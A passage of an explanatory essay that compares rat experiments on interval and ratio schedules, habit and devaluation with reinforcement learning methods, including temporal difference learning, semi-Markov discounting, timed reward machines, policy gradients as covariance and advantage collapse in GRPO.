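The learner updates the first term on the right only when a reward arrives, but it updates the overall rates of rewards and tones continuously. Both should cover the same period, since combining an hour-old estimate with a minute-old one could mislead. If that period is about an hour, each reward should move the first term about 1/60 of the way towards the new evidence when there are 60 rewards an hour, and about 1/6 of the way when there are six. Learning per reward is then proportional to the time between rewards. The reason for adjusting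 the period, according to *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, is that a short memory misses causes that came long before a reward, while a very long one invites false connections.

The mice might instead rehearse earlier pairings during the long gaps, much as in experience replay. To test this, Burke and colleagues played a different, unrewarded tone about once a minute during 600-second gaps. If the mice rehearsed whatever had happened recently, they should have rehearsed mostly the unrewarded tone. They still learned in nine pairings. The test may not rule out rehearsal that favours rewarded events, and Burke and colleagues accept that such rehearsal might be how the brain carries out the learning their model describes.

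These experiments studied cue learning, not lever pressing on a schedule. The mice did not have to do anything to earn the sugar, so there was no feedback function to learn. None of the experiments tested the effect of devaluing the sugar.

There is also reason to doubt that the rule extends to pressing. If it did, rats on a 45-second interval schedule would learn three times as much from each reward as rats on a 15-second schedule, so they would learn as much in the same time in the box. But Garr and colleagues found that the 45-second rats took longer to become goal-directed. The results may be compatible, because a longer interval schedule also lengthens the wait between most presses and the food, whereas Burke and colleagues kept the delay from tone to sugar fixed.

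### Putting the gap into the learner's input

The standard rival to the backward-looking model is temporal difference learning, a widely used machine learning algorithm. At each time step the learner compares what it expected with what it now has reason to expect. The prediction error is

δ = r + γV′ − V

where r is the reward just received, V is the future reward the learner expected a moment ago, V′ is what it expects now, and γ is a discount factor. A positive error raises the earlier expectation, and a negative one lowers it.

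Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, used this algorithm to explain a related finding from an experiment that added extra water rather than varying the spacing of pairings. They trained 30 mice with an odour that was followed by water 75% of the time, then gave some of them extra water without warning in trials that had been blank. These mice licked less at the odour, although it was still followed by water 75% of the time. Other mice received the same extra water after a second odour, and they kept licking at the first. The dopamine response to the first odour fell in both groups, but much less in the mice that received the second odour before the extra water.

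A temporal difference learner can reproduce this pattern if it predicts reward during the gap between trials. When the odour appears, no water has arrived yet, so the prediction error is the jump in expected reward. Suppose this expectation is 0.1 during the gap and 0.7 at the odour. Ignoring discounting, the jump is 0.6. Unannounced water raises the expectation during the gap, say to 0.4, and the jump falls to 0.3. If the learner has no states for the gap, its expectation there stays at zero, so the jump is 0.7 with or without the extra water and the learner cannot reproduce the pattern seen in the mice.

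The predictions also depend on how the learner represents the gap. A version that timed the gap perfectly wrongly predicted a similar fall in both groups. The best version had two gap states, one for waiting and one for being about to start, and the probability it assigned to the second grew as time passed. The licking supports this version. In the group with unannounced water, mice stopped licking after an odour that meant no water and gradually resumed as the next trial approached, so their expectations seem to have changed while nothing was happening.

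Qian and colleagues also trained small recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one time step to the next, only on the sequence of odours and water. The networks developed a similar representation of the gap without anyone designing its states by hand. A machine can evidently learn what empty time means, but only if that time is in its input. A network whose simulation jumps from one trial to the next has no input from which to build a gap state.

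Neither model explains both sets of results. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 parameter settings for ANCCR, and none reproduced the difference between signalled and unsignalled extra water. Burke and colleagues fitted a temporal difference learner with gap states to their spacing data, and it needed more total time to learn as the gaps grew. That learner represented time in a way that Qian and colleagues had also found unsatisfactory, so the fit did not test their best version.

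That version would probably need a further change. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that temporal difference learners with fixed learning parameters do not adapt to the pace of events as ANCCR does. When Burke and colleagues tied the learning rate to the time between rewards, the algorithm fit the data nearly as well as their own model, although total learning time still rose with spacing. They object that the algorithm does not include such a rule. A developer could add one, but the program would then need a measure of elapsed time.

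### Free pressing and separate trials

Elapsed time also helps distinguish a free-operant procedure from a discrete-trial procedure, in which the experimenter offers and withdraws the chance to respond. Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017) studied both in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, using a fixed ratio schedule that delivered one reward for every five presses.

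In the discrete-trial version, a lever slid into the box at the start of each trial. The fifth press delivered the reward and retracted the lever, which came back a minute later. Each session had 30 trials. If the rat did not finish within a minute, the lever retracted without a reward. In the free version, the lever stayed in the box and the rat could begin the next five presses at any time.

Vandaele and colleagues had rats work for either sugar solution or grain pellets, and devalued the reward in two ways. Before some tests, the rats had free access to the reward for an hour, which makes a rat tired of that particular food. Other tests followed training that paired the reward with illness.

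| Procedure | Reward | How it lost value | Did rats press less for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trials | Sugar | Free access | No, after the first few sessions |
| Separate trials | Sugar | Illness | No |
| Separate trials | Pellets | Free access | Mostly yes |
| Separate trials | Pellets | Illness | No |
| Free pressing | Sugar | Free access | Yes, even after 43 sessions |

The sugar results suggest that separate trials quickly turned pressing into a habit. In the first experiment, rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session of five-press trials, but after six sessions the effect was no longer significant. In a later experiment, the 11 rats that pressed for sugar in separate trials were insensitive to devaluation after five sessions and again after 15. The ten rats that pressed freely for sugar were sensitive at every test.

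The pellet results are harder to interpret. Rats took in more calories when they filled up on pellets than on sugar, so they may have pressed less because they were less hungry. The illness test avoids that problem, and in that test the pellet-trained rats pressed as much as controls. Vandaele and colleagues suspect that these rats had also formed a habit, but say that confirming this would take further experiments.

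As they explain it, the lever's arrival is a noticeable signal that reward is available, and repeated reward links pressing to that signal. The rats' behaviour became more automatic. They began pressing sooner after the lever appeared, pressed faster and more evenly, and stopped checking the food tray partway through the five presses. The signal might also work without creating a habit, by reminding the rat of food, which prompts it to press. In that case the rat could still know what pressing produces but press anyway because of the signal.

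Vandaele and colleagues ran the free and discrete-trial experiments separately instead of dividing one set of rats between the two procedures, which weakens the comparison. Besides the signal, the procedures differed in certainty and spacing, because lever retraction let the rat know exactly when the reward had come and the enforced minute spread the rewards out. The experiments therefore cannot show which of these three differences produced the habit.

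These results pose a problem for predictions based on the schedule. Both procedures used a ratio schedule, which should favour goal-directed action, judging by the 1983 experiment. Rate-correlation theory seems to predict the same. A rat that finishes its five presses within a few seconds and then waits a minute will have some 20-second samples with five presses and one reward, and others with no presses or rewards. The correlation between presses and rewards across samples is close to 1, yet the rats trained with sugar became insensitive to its value. However, this case falls outside the free-operant behaviour that the theory is meant to cover.

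### Related experiments with signals

Another laboratory also found habits when the insertion of a lever marked each trial. In these experiments, reviewed in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, rats formed a habit whether every insertion or only some led to a reward. When a tone marked the trials instead, they formed a habit only if every tone led to a reward. So whether dividing a session into trials produces a habit depends on how noticeable the signal is and how reliably it predicts the reward.

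*Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats with two available responses were insensitive to devaluation. The rats came to press mostly the lever that matched the current signal, and pressed more during signals than between them. Vandaele and colleagues cite earlier studies in which rats formed habits after long training with signals, even though they had two responses with different outcomes. Signals may therefore weaken the protection against habits that a second lever gave in Kosaki and Dickinson's experiment.

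The five-press sequence is a less likely cause. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, rats learned a sequence of five different responses without cues, and a devaluation test after extended training found no evidence of habit. That task differs in several ways from pressing one lever five times, so the result only indirectly supports the idea that the signal matters more than the sequence.

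### How close a trial is to an episode

Of the procedures in these experiments, lever insertion is the most similar to episodic training. A rat's trial, like an episode of the cooking task, ends either with success or at a fixed limit. In both cases someone else decides when the next attempt starts, and each attempt starts in much the same way.

The analogy is weaker between trials. A machine's reset can be instantaneous, whereas the rat spends a minute in the box without a lever. The rat remembers the last trial, its hunger changes over the session, and it can learn how long the lever is usually absent. The interval also makes the lever's return informative, because pressing can now be rewarded when a moment earlier it could not. An agent that experiences only the episodes has no such contrast, because it never observes the world without being able to act.

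The rat procedure is therefore a good model of how episodes limit and repeat an agent's opportunities, but a poor model of a reset that takes no time. A closer counterpart would be a machine task that kept running between attempts, so that the agent still received observations but could not take useful actions. If the rat results carried over to such a task, a noticeable start signal might produce habit even with a ratio-like reward, which is the opposite of what we would predict by classifying the task by its schedule.

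## Formal analysis: an interval schedule counted in steps and in seconds

A machine task that keeps running while the agent does nothing can contain an interval schedule. In one such task, each episode lasts 600 steps, with each step standing for one second, and begins with an empty simulated food box. At the start of each step, if the box is empty, a pellet drops into it with probability q = 0.05. The agent then either responds or waits. A response earns a reward of 1 and empties the box if it holds a pellet, and earns nothing otherwise. A pellet stays in the box until the agent responds or the episode ends, when the task resets.

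This is a random interval schedule with an average interval of 20 seconds, and it is also an ordinary episodic task. The claim that episodic learning has no interval schedules is therefore too strong.

In formal terms, the task is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. Such a process consists of states, actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state and reward, which depend only on the current state and action. The two states here are "full" and "empty". The agent cannot see into the box, so the state is hidden, but the time since the last response shows how likely each state is. Every response leaves the box empty, whether or not it earned a pellet. After a pause of k seconds, the chance that the next response pays is therefore

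1 − 0.95^k

The table compares this schedule with a random ratio schedule that rewards each response with a probability of 40.1%. With that probability, the two schedules give the same reward at one response every ten seconds.

| Seconds between responses | Chance that a response pays, interval | Rewards per minute, interval | Rewards per minute, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95.4% | 0.95 | 0.40 |
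| 20 | 64.2% | 1.92 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 2.71 | 4.82 |
| 1 | 5.0% | 3.00 | 24.08 |

Doubling the response rate from one every ten seconds to one every five raises the return over an episode from about 24 to 27 (about 13%) on the interval schedule and from about 24 to 48 (100%) on the ratio schedule. So the interval schedule's feedback function still flattens when time is counted in steps and the task resets.

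The 13% depends on evenly spaced responses, which require the agent to remember when it last responded. An agent without memory can only respond with a fixed probability on each step. If that probability is 10%, the agent also averages one response every ten seconds, but it earns 2.07 rewards a minute instead of 2.41, because some responses follow each other closely and some pellets go uncollected for a long time. Doubling the probability to 20% raises this to 2.50, a gain of 21%.

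### How an interval schedule collapses into a ratio schedule

If the agent cannot wait and must respond on every step, its last response always came one step ago, so k is always 1 and each response is rewarded with probability 0.05, whatever happened before. This is a random ratio schedule that rewards one response in 20 on average. The interval and ratio schedules would then produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities, so training could not produce different dispositions depending on which schedule the designer had in mind.

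The feedback function also reduces to a single point, because an agent that must respond on every step has no response rate to vary. If rates are measured per second instead of per step, the function becomes a straight line, because a computer that runs twice as many steps per second collects twice as many rewards per second.

Something similar can happen when the agent can wait but responding carries no penalty, so the best policy is to respond on every step. Early in training, the agent sometimes waits by chance, and its trajectories contain evidence that a response is more likely to be rewarded after a pause. As the agent learns to respond on every step, the pauses disappear, and the new data look like data from a ratio schedule.

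A small penalty per response prevents this. If each response subtracts 0.1 points, responding every second on the interval schedule loses 3 points a minute, while responding every ten seconds gains 1.8, the most possible at any regular pace. On the ratio schedule in the table, the best pace is still one response per second. An agent could therefore learn to respond ten times faster on the ratio schedule than on the interval schedule, in a simulation that counts only steps.

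An interval schedule thus requires that the agent be able to wait. Any action other than the response will do if it uses up a step, so the environment does not need a separate "wait" action. In a game where berries regrow, for example, walking to another bush gives the first one time to recover.

The environment must also keep changing while the agent waits. If pellets could drop only on steps when the agent responds, each response would produce a pellet with probability 0.05 however long the pause before it, and the schedule would again be a random ratio schedule. Zhao (2020), in *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning*, points out that Markov decision processes implicitly assume an environment that changes only when the agent acts, which he considers inappropriate for many problems, such as those where choosing an action takes noticeable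 time.

The food box satisfies the assumption because waiting is an available action and each wait moves the simulation forward. But the program that controls the agent could compute for an hour between two steps without a pellet dropping. If an agent instead submits work to a scoring service limited to one submission an hour, time spent computing does bring the next submission closer.

Finally, the reward must stay until the agent collects it. If each pellet vanished at the end of the step on which it appeared, a response would be rewarded with probability 0.05 after any pause, and an agent that responded twice as often would collect twice as many pellets. If each pellet lasted five seconds, the schedule would be intermediate, and a longer pause would raise the chance of reward only up to five seconds.

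### Actions that take different amounts of time

The food box represents a ten-second pause as nine waits followed by a response. One can also treat the pause and the response as a single ten-second action. This requires a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions can take different amounts of time.

Bradtke and Duff, in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Continuous-Time Markov Decision Problems*, adapted standard learning algorithms to such processes. When the agent takes an action, the process draws the next state as usual and also draws the time until that state arrives. Reward may flow in during that time. An ordinary learner multiplies the value of the next state by a fixed discount factor γ, however long the transition took. Bradtke and Duff's learner multiplies it by

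e^(−βτ)

where τ is the time the transition took and β sets how steeply value falls with delay. With β = 0.01 per second, a state that arrives after one second keeps 99% of its value, and one that arrives after a minute keeps 55%. If every transition takes exactly one unit of time, the factor is the same each time and the process becomes an ordinary Markov decision process.

Discounting per decision instead of per second can reverse what the agent should do on an interval schedule. Suppose an agent at the food box picks one pause and repeats it indefinitely, with no penalty for responding. The table gives the total discounted reward under each method, with a factor of 0.99.

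| Pause before each response | Value, discounted per decision | Value, discounted per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| 5 seconds | 22.4 | 4.39 |
| 10 seconds | 39.7 | 3.80 |
| 60 seconds | 94.4 | 1.15 |

On the interval schedule, an agent that discounts per decision should take the longest pause available, because a long pause is discounted no more than a short one and makes the response more likely to be rewarded. An agent that discounts per second should respond as fast as it can. On the ratio schedule, all pauses are equally good for the first agent, while the shortest is again best for the second. The two methods of discounting give the same result only when every decision takes one second, as in the first row.

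Bradtke and Duff demonstrated their version of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, on a problem in which customers arrive at random times and a program sends each one to one of two queues. Whatever the program does, customers keep arriving and finishing. When both servers work at the same speed, the best policy is to choose the shorter queue. They trained a neural network for 150,000 updates and found that it approached a good policy rather slowly, but the algorithm did not require time to be simulated in equal steps.

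Because its pellets are hidden, the food box belongs to the wider class of partially observable semi-Markov decision processes. *Bayes Adaptive Semi Markov Decision Processes* (Kohar, 2023) presents a solver for this class that handles both episodic and non-episodic problems, so episodes are compatible with hidden states and variable durations.

### The cost of speed and the cost of lost time

A rat presses the lever at a moderate pace, which Niv, Daw and Dayan explain in *How fast to work* as the best compromise between two costs. In their model, the agent chooses both an action and a latency τ, the time it will take to complete that action. The actions are lever-pressing, nose-poking into the food tray, and "other", which includes grooming and sniffing.

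Completing a press in τ seconds carries a penalty of C/τ, so halving the time doubles the penalty. The press also has an opportunity cost of Rτ, the reward forgone during that time, where R is the average net reward per second over the whole session. A rat that earns the equivalent of two pellets a minute gives up about a third of a pellet by spending ten seconds on one press. The agent's goal is to maximise R, which is all rewards minus all penalties, divided by the total time.

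Leaving out terms that do not depend on the latency, the value of a press is

P(τ)G − C/τ − Rτ

where P(τ) is the probability that the press produces food and G is how much better off the agent is with food in the tray. On a ratio schedule, P is the same for every latency, so the best latency balances the two costs:

C/τ² = R, which gives τ = √(C/R)

On a random interval schedule with average interval T, P(τ) is 1 − e^(−τ/T), the continuous version of 1 − 0.95^k. The condition becomes

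C/τ² + (G/T)e^(−τ/T) = R

The left side is the gain from taking a moment longer, and the right side is the loss. The interval schedule adds a second gain, a better chance of food, so for the same C and R the best latency is always longer than on a ratio schedule.

For illustration, suppose food is worth 1, C is 0.5, and eating takes no time. On a ratio schedule where one press in five produces food, the best latency is 5 seconds and food arrives every 25 seconds on average. On an interval schedule with an average interval of 25 seconds, the same agent's best latency is about 12 seconds. It presses less than half as often but still earns 1.9 rewards a minute, compared with 2.4 on the ratio schedule.

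Niv, Daw and Dayan ran the corresponding simulation with a random ratio schedule that rewarded one press in ten on average. For the interval schedule, they copied the times between rewards from the ratio-trained agent. Both agents pressed at a steady rate except when they paused to eat, but the interval agent pressed considerably more slowly, as animals on yoked interval schedules do.

The average reward rate affects every action, including those that produce no food. In another simulation, on an interval schedule averaging 25 seconds, raising the value of food by 50% made the agent press more often and groom faster, because each second spent grooming now meant more forgone reward. *Tonic dopamine* (Niv, Daw and colleagues, 2006) gives an equation for ratio schedules that contains the square root above, so the average reward rate must quadruple to halve the best latency, although the paper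 describes that latency as inversely proportional to the rate.

They also propose that the brain signals the average reward through its background level of dopamine. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost (2016)* tested this idea with healthy people in two tasks that required effort and, according to its title, found a result that conflicts with it. This result challenges the proposed role of dopamine but not the calculation of the best latency.

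The model has limits that matter for machines. Niv and colleagues calculated the best behaviour of a fully trained agent and did not simulate learning. They also gave the agent the state that each schedule requires. On the interval schedule, this state included the time since the last press, and the agent could time its actions exactly. Niv, Daw and Dayan acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume an animal automatically has the right states for its schedule.

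The model also explains response speed but not devaluation. Niv and colleagues present it as an account of habitual behaviour, though they expect the choice of speed to matter for goal-directed actions too. Both agents in the yoked simulation chose in the same way, and one was slower only because it was rewarded for pausing.

### When lost time costs nothing

Niv and colleagues chose average reward as the goal because free lever pressing is cyclic and no experimenter divides it into trials. They report that discounting future rewards exponentially gives the same qualitative results. A learner with no deadline that uses neither average reward nor discounting lacks the penalty for delay that keeps a rat from responding slowly.

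In the simplest episodic setting, as Zhao describes it, the return is undiscounted. Suppose an episode at the food box ends after 20 responses instead of after 600 seconds. On the interval schedule, responding every second gives an expected return of 1, every ten seconds gives 8, and every minute gives 19. The slowest episode takes 20 minutes and the fastest takes 20 seconds, but the return includes no penalty for the extra time. On the ratio schedule, all three paces give a return of 8.

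In Niv and colleagues' equations, R is zero for such a task, so √(C/R) has no finite value. If there is any penalty for speed, the agent should always take longer, on either schedule. Without a penalty, a ratio schedule gives the agent no reason to prefer one pace to another. The model therefore no longer predicts faster responding on ratio schedules.

An agent that maximises the return of an episode gains nothing by finishing early. Finishing early can let the program start the next episode sooner, but the return leaves out whatever the agent earns in later episodes. For a rat, the next pellet does count, because it belongs to the same session.

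With a deadline, losing time reduces the return again. In the original 600-second task, the return is 600 times the average reward per second, so maximising one maximises the other. A discount per second or a small penalty for every step also works. But a developer chooses whether to add any of these, whereas a hungry rat loses time whatever the experimenter decides.

Di Gioia (2026) had to make that choice explicitly in *Learning When to Act*, which describes a program that learns how many seconds to wait before its next action. Its goal is to maximise reward divided by the chosen wait, averaged over decisions, and its training signal also accounts for the length of the wait. Over five random seeds, the full system scored 22.8% higher on efficiency than one with a fixed wait.

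This goal differs from the rat's reward rate in Niv and colleagues' model. Suppose an agent earns 1 after a one-second wait and 1 more after a nine-second wait. Averaging the two ratios gives 0.56 per second, but the agent earned 2 in ten seconds, or 0.2 per second. Averaging over decisions gives short waits too much weight. Even a developer who deliberately penalizes delay can therefore set a different penalty from the one an animal faces.

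### Clocks in the reward rule

Another approach puts the timing into the rule that assigns rewards and leaves the learning algorithm largely unchanged. A reward machine is a small set of rules that tracks what has happened in a task, such as whether a taxi has picked up its passenger, and gives rewards accordingly. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to these machines. A rule in a timed reward machine can require a clock to be above or below some number, and can reset it to zero.

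A fixed interval schedule needs only one clock. A response when the clock reads 60 or more earns a reward and resets the clock, and an earlier response earns nothing. The agent chooses a delay along with each action, each action takes one unit of time, and the return discounts rewards by elapsed time. The agent's state includes the clock reading, whereas the oven timer in Pednekar and colleagues' task is hidden from the cook.

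A random interval schedule is harder to fit into Roy and colleagues' formulation. A delay there advances the clocks but does not change the probabilities of what happens next in the environment, so a long delay cannot make it more likely that a pellet has dropped. A developer would have to model the pause as a series of ordinary one-step actions, as in the food box.

Roy and colleagues prove different results for clocks that count whole units and clocks that run continuously. If the clock counts whole units and has a largest relevant value, the task has finitely many states and actions, so an optimal policy exists. Q-learning finds it under the usual conditions, which include trying every action in every state infinitely often.

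With continuous time, a best policy may not exist. In one of their examples, the agent earns 5 if it delays its first action by more than zero and less than one unit, and then earns 7 for a prompt second action. Delaying slightly lowers the return, so a shorter delay is always better, but a delay of exactly zero brings a penalty of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delay of 0.1 gives a return of about 11.13, and shorter delays bring the return closer to 11.3 without reaching it. Counting in whole steps rules out all the rewarded delays, so the agent can choose only a delay of zero, for a return of about −3.7, or a delay of one, for about −4.1.

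Finer steps would help, but the number of states grows quickly. Two clocks that run up to 15 have 256 combinations of readings in whole units and 22,801 in tenths. Roy and colleagues instead let the agent choose delays just before, at or just after a whole number. They prove that Q-learning with these choices can come as close as desired to the best possible return, for episodes of limited length and some discount factor below 1. The proof relies on a discount factor near 1, because the return is then almost linear in the timing, and a linear function reaches its maximum at the edge of the permitted range.

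In experiments with simulated taxis and a slippery grid, this method often earned more reward than whole-unit clocks when the task required substantial delays. In one taxi task, however, it had to handle more than 23 million possible states instead of 127,500, although the learner visited only about 3,000 of them.

The argument about edges applies to a fixed interval schedule, where the best time to respond is as soon as the interval ends. It does not carry over directly to the earlier example from Niv and colleagues' model, where the best latency, about 12 seconds, comes from balancing smooth curves and lies well inside the permitted range.

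The behavior of such a schedule depends on how long a step is compared with the average interval. With one-second steps, the food box behaves almost exactly like its continuous counterpart, and its highest possible reward rate is 3 a minute instead of 3.08. If each step lasted 20 seconds, a response would be rewarded 64% of the time after one step and 87% after two, so the agent would gain little by waiting. With one-minute steps, 95% of responses would be rewarded even without an extra wait, and the schedule would be hard to distinguish from one that rewards every response.

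## Formal analysis: what a gradient update takes from a schedule

A schedule can affect a machine learner only through the numbers used in its updates. In a policy gradient method, these are the return of each sampled trajectory and its score, which measures how the trajectory's probability would change if the parameters changed. The expected update equals the covariance between return and score. This resembles rate-correlation theory, in which a rat's goal-directed control depends on whether its rates of lever pressing and food delivery are correlated.

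### The policy gradient as a covariance

Take a learner with one adjustable parameter, θ. Write x for a trajectory, p(x) for its probability and R(x) for its return. The expected return is

J = Σ p(x)R(x)

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. To increase J, the training program needs the slope dJ/dθ. Changing θ does not change the return of a given trajectory, only its probability. By calculus, dp/dθ equals p times the slope of log p, so

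dJ/dθ = Σ p(x)R(x)S(x) = E[RS]

where S(x) is the slope of log p(x), called the score, and E means the average over trajectories. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this step the log derivative trick. It turns a slope into an average, which a program can estimate by running the task many times.

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, for every step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the environment moves to the next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain θ. *Policy Gradient with Second Order Momentum* (2025) proves that the score depends only on the policy's log-probabilities, so the program can compute it without knowing how the environment works. The schedule affects the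 update only through the states and rewards in the sampled trajectories.

Finally, the probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1 whatever the value of θ, so making some more probable must make others less probable. The score therefore averages zero. Since a covariance is E[RS] − E[R]E[S], and the second term is zero,

dJ/dθ = Cov(R, S)

Han and Hu (2026) use this identity in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* to analyse the training of language models. The identity implies that adding a constant to every return leaves the expected update unchanged, so a program can subtract a baseline, such as the average return, to reduce noise.

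### A learner with one response probability

In the simulated food box, a pellet drops into an empty box with probability q = 0.05 per step. Suppose the learner has no memory and responds with probability θ on every step.

Each response adds 1/θ to the score, and each wait subtracts 1/(1 − θ). At θ = 0.1, these are 10 and about 1.11. An episode of 600 steps with 60 responses, the expected number, has a score of zero, and one with 66 responses has a score of about 67. In general, the score is the number of responses N minus its expected value, divided by θ(1 − θ), so

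dJ/dθ = Cov(R, N)/(θ(1 − θ))

For this learner, the policy gradient matches rate-correlation theory up to scaling. It is proportional to the covariance between the number of responses and the amount of reward across episodes, instead of across 20-second samples.

Its size depends on the schedule. On the interval schedule, the long-run chance that a response pays is

P = q/(θ + q − θq)

The reward per step is θP, or θq/(θ + q − θq), and its slope is

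q²/(θ + q − θq)²

The interval slope is P². On a ratio schedule with the same chance of reward per response, the reward per step is also θP, but P stays fixed when θ changes, so the slope is P. Because P is below 1, the interval slope is always smaller than the ratio slope.

| Response probability θ | Slope, ratio | Slope, interval | Correlation, ratio | Correlation, interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
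| 0.02 | 0.725 | 0.525 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.345 | 0.119 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.009 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The last two columns give the correlation between responses and rewards across long episodes. When the learner responds rarely, the schedules hardly differ. At θ = 0.5, the ratio slope is about ten times the interval slope. With the simplest estimator, a program would need roughly 80 episodes on the ratio schedule, and roughly 8,000 on the interval schedule, to get a slope estimate two standard errors from zero.

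So a flat schedule gives a weak learning signal, but that does not make the learner more habitual. Suppose one learner reaches θ = 0.3 on the ratio schedule and another reaches it on the interval schedule. The interval learner may have taken longer, but the two are now the same program with the same stored number. If the pellets lose their value and neither learner makes further updates, both keep responding on 30% of steps.

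### Matched schedules and immediate reward

Two learners with the same θ can receive both the same reward probability and the same reward rate. Rats set their own pace, so the 1983 experiment needed one comparison matched on probability and another matched on rate. Perez and Dickinson (2019) report in their preprint, *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, that ratio-trained rats were sensitive to devaluation in both comparisons and interval-trained rats in neither. They conclude that reward probability is unlikely to be the main determinant of goal-directed control, and they count reinforcement learning among the approaches that treat it as a determinant.

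Their criticism applies to a learner that credits each response only with the reward that arrives on the same step. Such a learner cannot distinguish the matched schedules, because at θ = 0.1 a response earns 0.345 on average and a wait earns nothing on either schedule.

A learner that uses the whole return can distinguish the two schedules, because the return includes a response's effect on later rewards. On the interval schedule, collecting a pellet empties the box. If the learner had waited, the pellet would have stayed there and added an average of 0.655 to later rewards. Collecting it now therefore gains only 1 − 0.655 = 0.345. A response collects a pellet 34.5% of the time, so its average gain is 0.345 × 0.345 = 0.119, the interval slope in the table. On the ratio schedule, responding now does not reduce later rewards, so the average gain is the full 0.345.

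Discounting gives intermediate results. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the estimated gain on the interval schedule is 0.217, because the later loss counts for less. How well a policy gradient method distinguishes matched schedules therefore depends on how much later reward its return includes.

### A level in the rat, a change in the machine

In rate-correlation theory, the covariance sets the current level of goal-directed control, whereas in a policy gradient method it sets the next change in the parameters.

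The theory divides the covariance between responses and rewards by both standard deviations to get a correlation. In their simulations, Perez and Dickinson gave equal weight to the latest correlation and the average of earlier ones. If a rat's average so far is 0.4 and its latest correlation is zero, its goal-directed strength falls to 0.2 and its behavior becomes more habitual. If the covariance falls to zero for a machine learner, its parameters stop changing and it keeps its current policy.

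In the theory, goal-directed strength also represents how strongly the action causes the outcome, and people can report something like this. Perez and Dickinson describe a 2001 experiment in which Reed had participants press a key in a fictional investment task. Participants judged the key more effective after ratio training than after interval training, whether Reed matched the two schedules on reward probability or on reward rate.

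A policy gradient method does not require the policy to represent any such relation. The program multiplies the score by the return, uses the product to change the parameters, and can then discard both numbers. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the reward function need not be differentiable, because the method differentiates only the probabilities of the sampled actions. The reward can come from a separate program that the policy never observes. A policy may learn to represent reward if doing so helps it act, but the update rule does not guarantee this.

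The method changes the probability of each action in each situation, not the response rate as such. The response count appears in the formula only because the learner at the food box uses the same response probability in every situation. Suppose it has a separate probability for each number of steps since its last response, all starting at 0.1, and that each response subtracts 0.1 points. On the interval schedule, responding one step after the last response earns 0.083 points less on average than waiting, while responding after ten steps earns 0.038 more. The update therefore makes responding less probable for the first six steps after a response and more probable from the seventh. On the matched ratio schedule, responding earns 0.245 points more than waiting, regardless of the time since the last response. The learner can therefore acquire the rats' slower pace on interval schedules without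 measuring its response rate.

A machine's parameters usually stay fixed while a trajectory runs, whereas a rat in the theory adjusts its behaviour after every 20-second sample. The rat's behaviour in the tenth minute of training therefore already reflects the ninth, while the simple food-box learner uses the same θ at step 600 as at step 1. The machine also learns from many trajectories and the rat from one life, but this difference matters less and is not essential. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) explains that, under mild conditions, a program can estimate the full gradient from a single simulation.

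The two covariances can also differ when a third variable affects both responding and reward. Suppose free pellets arrive whenever a rat is lively, and the rat also presses more when lively. Pressing and food are then correlated, although pressing produces no food. If a machine policy observes the liveliness and adjusts its response probability to it, the score measures only how its actual response differs from the expected one in each state. That difference is random, so free pellets add nothing to the expected gradient.

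### Groups with equal scores

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used policy gradient method for language models. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the answer's advantage, which multiplies the answer's score in the update.

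In the earlier example of sixteen solutions to a mathematics problem, four of them right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

This calculation is close to a sample covariance. Han and Hu show that Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits division by the standard deviation, computes the sample covariance between reward and score multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. For sixteen answers the factor is 15/16, which the learning rate absorbs in practice. The division in standard GRPO makes the result a little more like a correlation, because doubling every reward no longer changes the update.

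When all sixteen answers earn the same reward, every difference from the average is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the checker's feedback is still valid but contributes nothing to the update, and that loss curves and accuracy can look stable while this happens. *ExTra* (2026) adds that any penalty for moving away from a reference model can still change the parameters.

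If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group gives no signal is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

as *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) derives. With sixteen answers, this is about 1 in 33,000 when the model succeeds half the time, 19% when it succeeds 90% of the time and 85% when it succeeds 99% of the time. The model therefore learns most from problems it sometimes solves. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum.

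The overtrained rat has a similar problem, because its steady pace weakens the correlation it experiences between pressing and reward. In both cases, the reason is that a covariance is zero whenever either of its two quantities is constant. Usually, the rat's pressing becomes steady while its rewards still vary by chance, whereas in GRPO the rewards become equal while the answers may still differ, as when a model writes sixteen different correct proofs.

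In rate-correlation theory, habit strength can still drive an overtrained rat's behaviour, but GRPO has no separate equivalent. Once a model always solves a problem, the reward term contributes nothing to updates from further practice on it. The model's behaviour on that problem may still change because updates from other problems alter the same parameters, but this has no obvious connection to a ratio or interval schedule.

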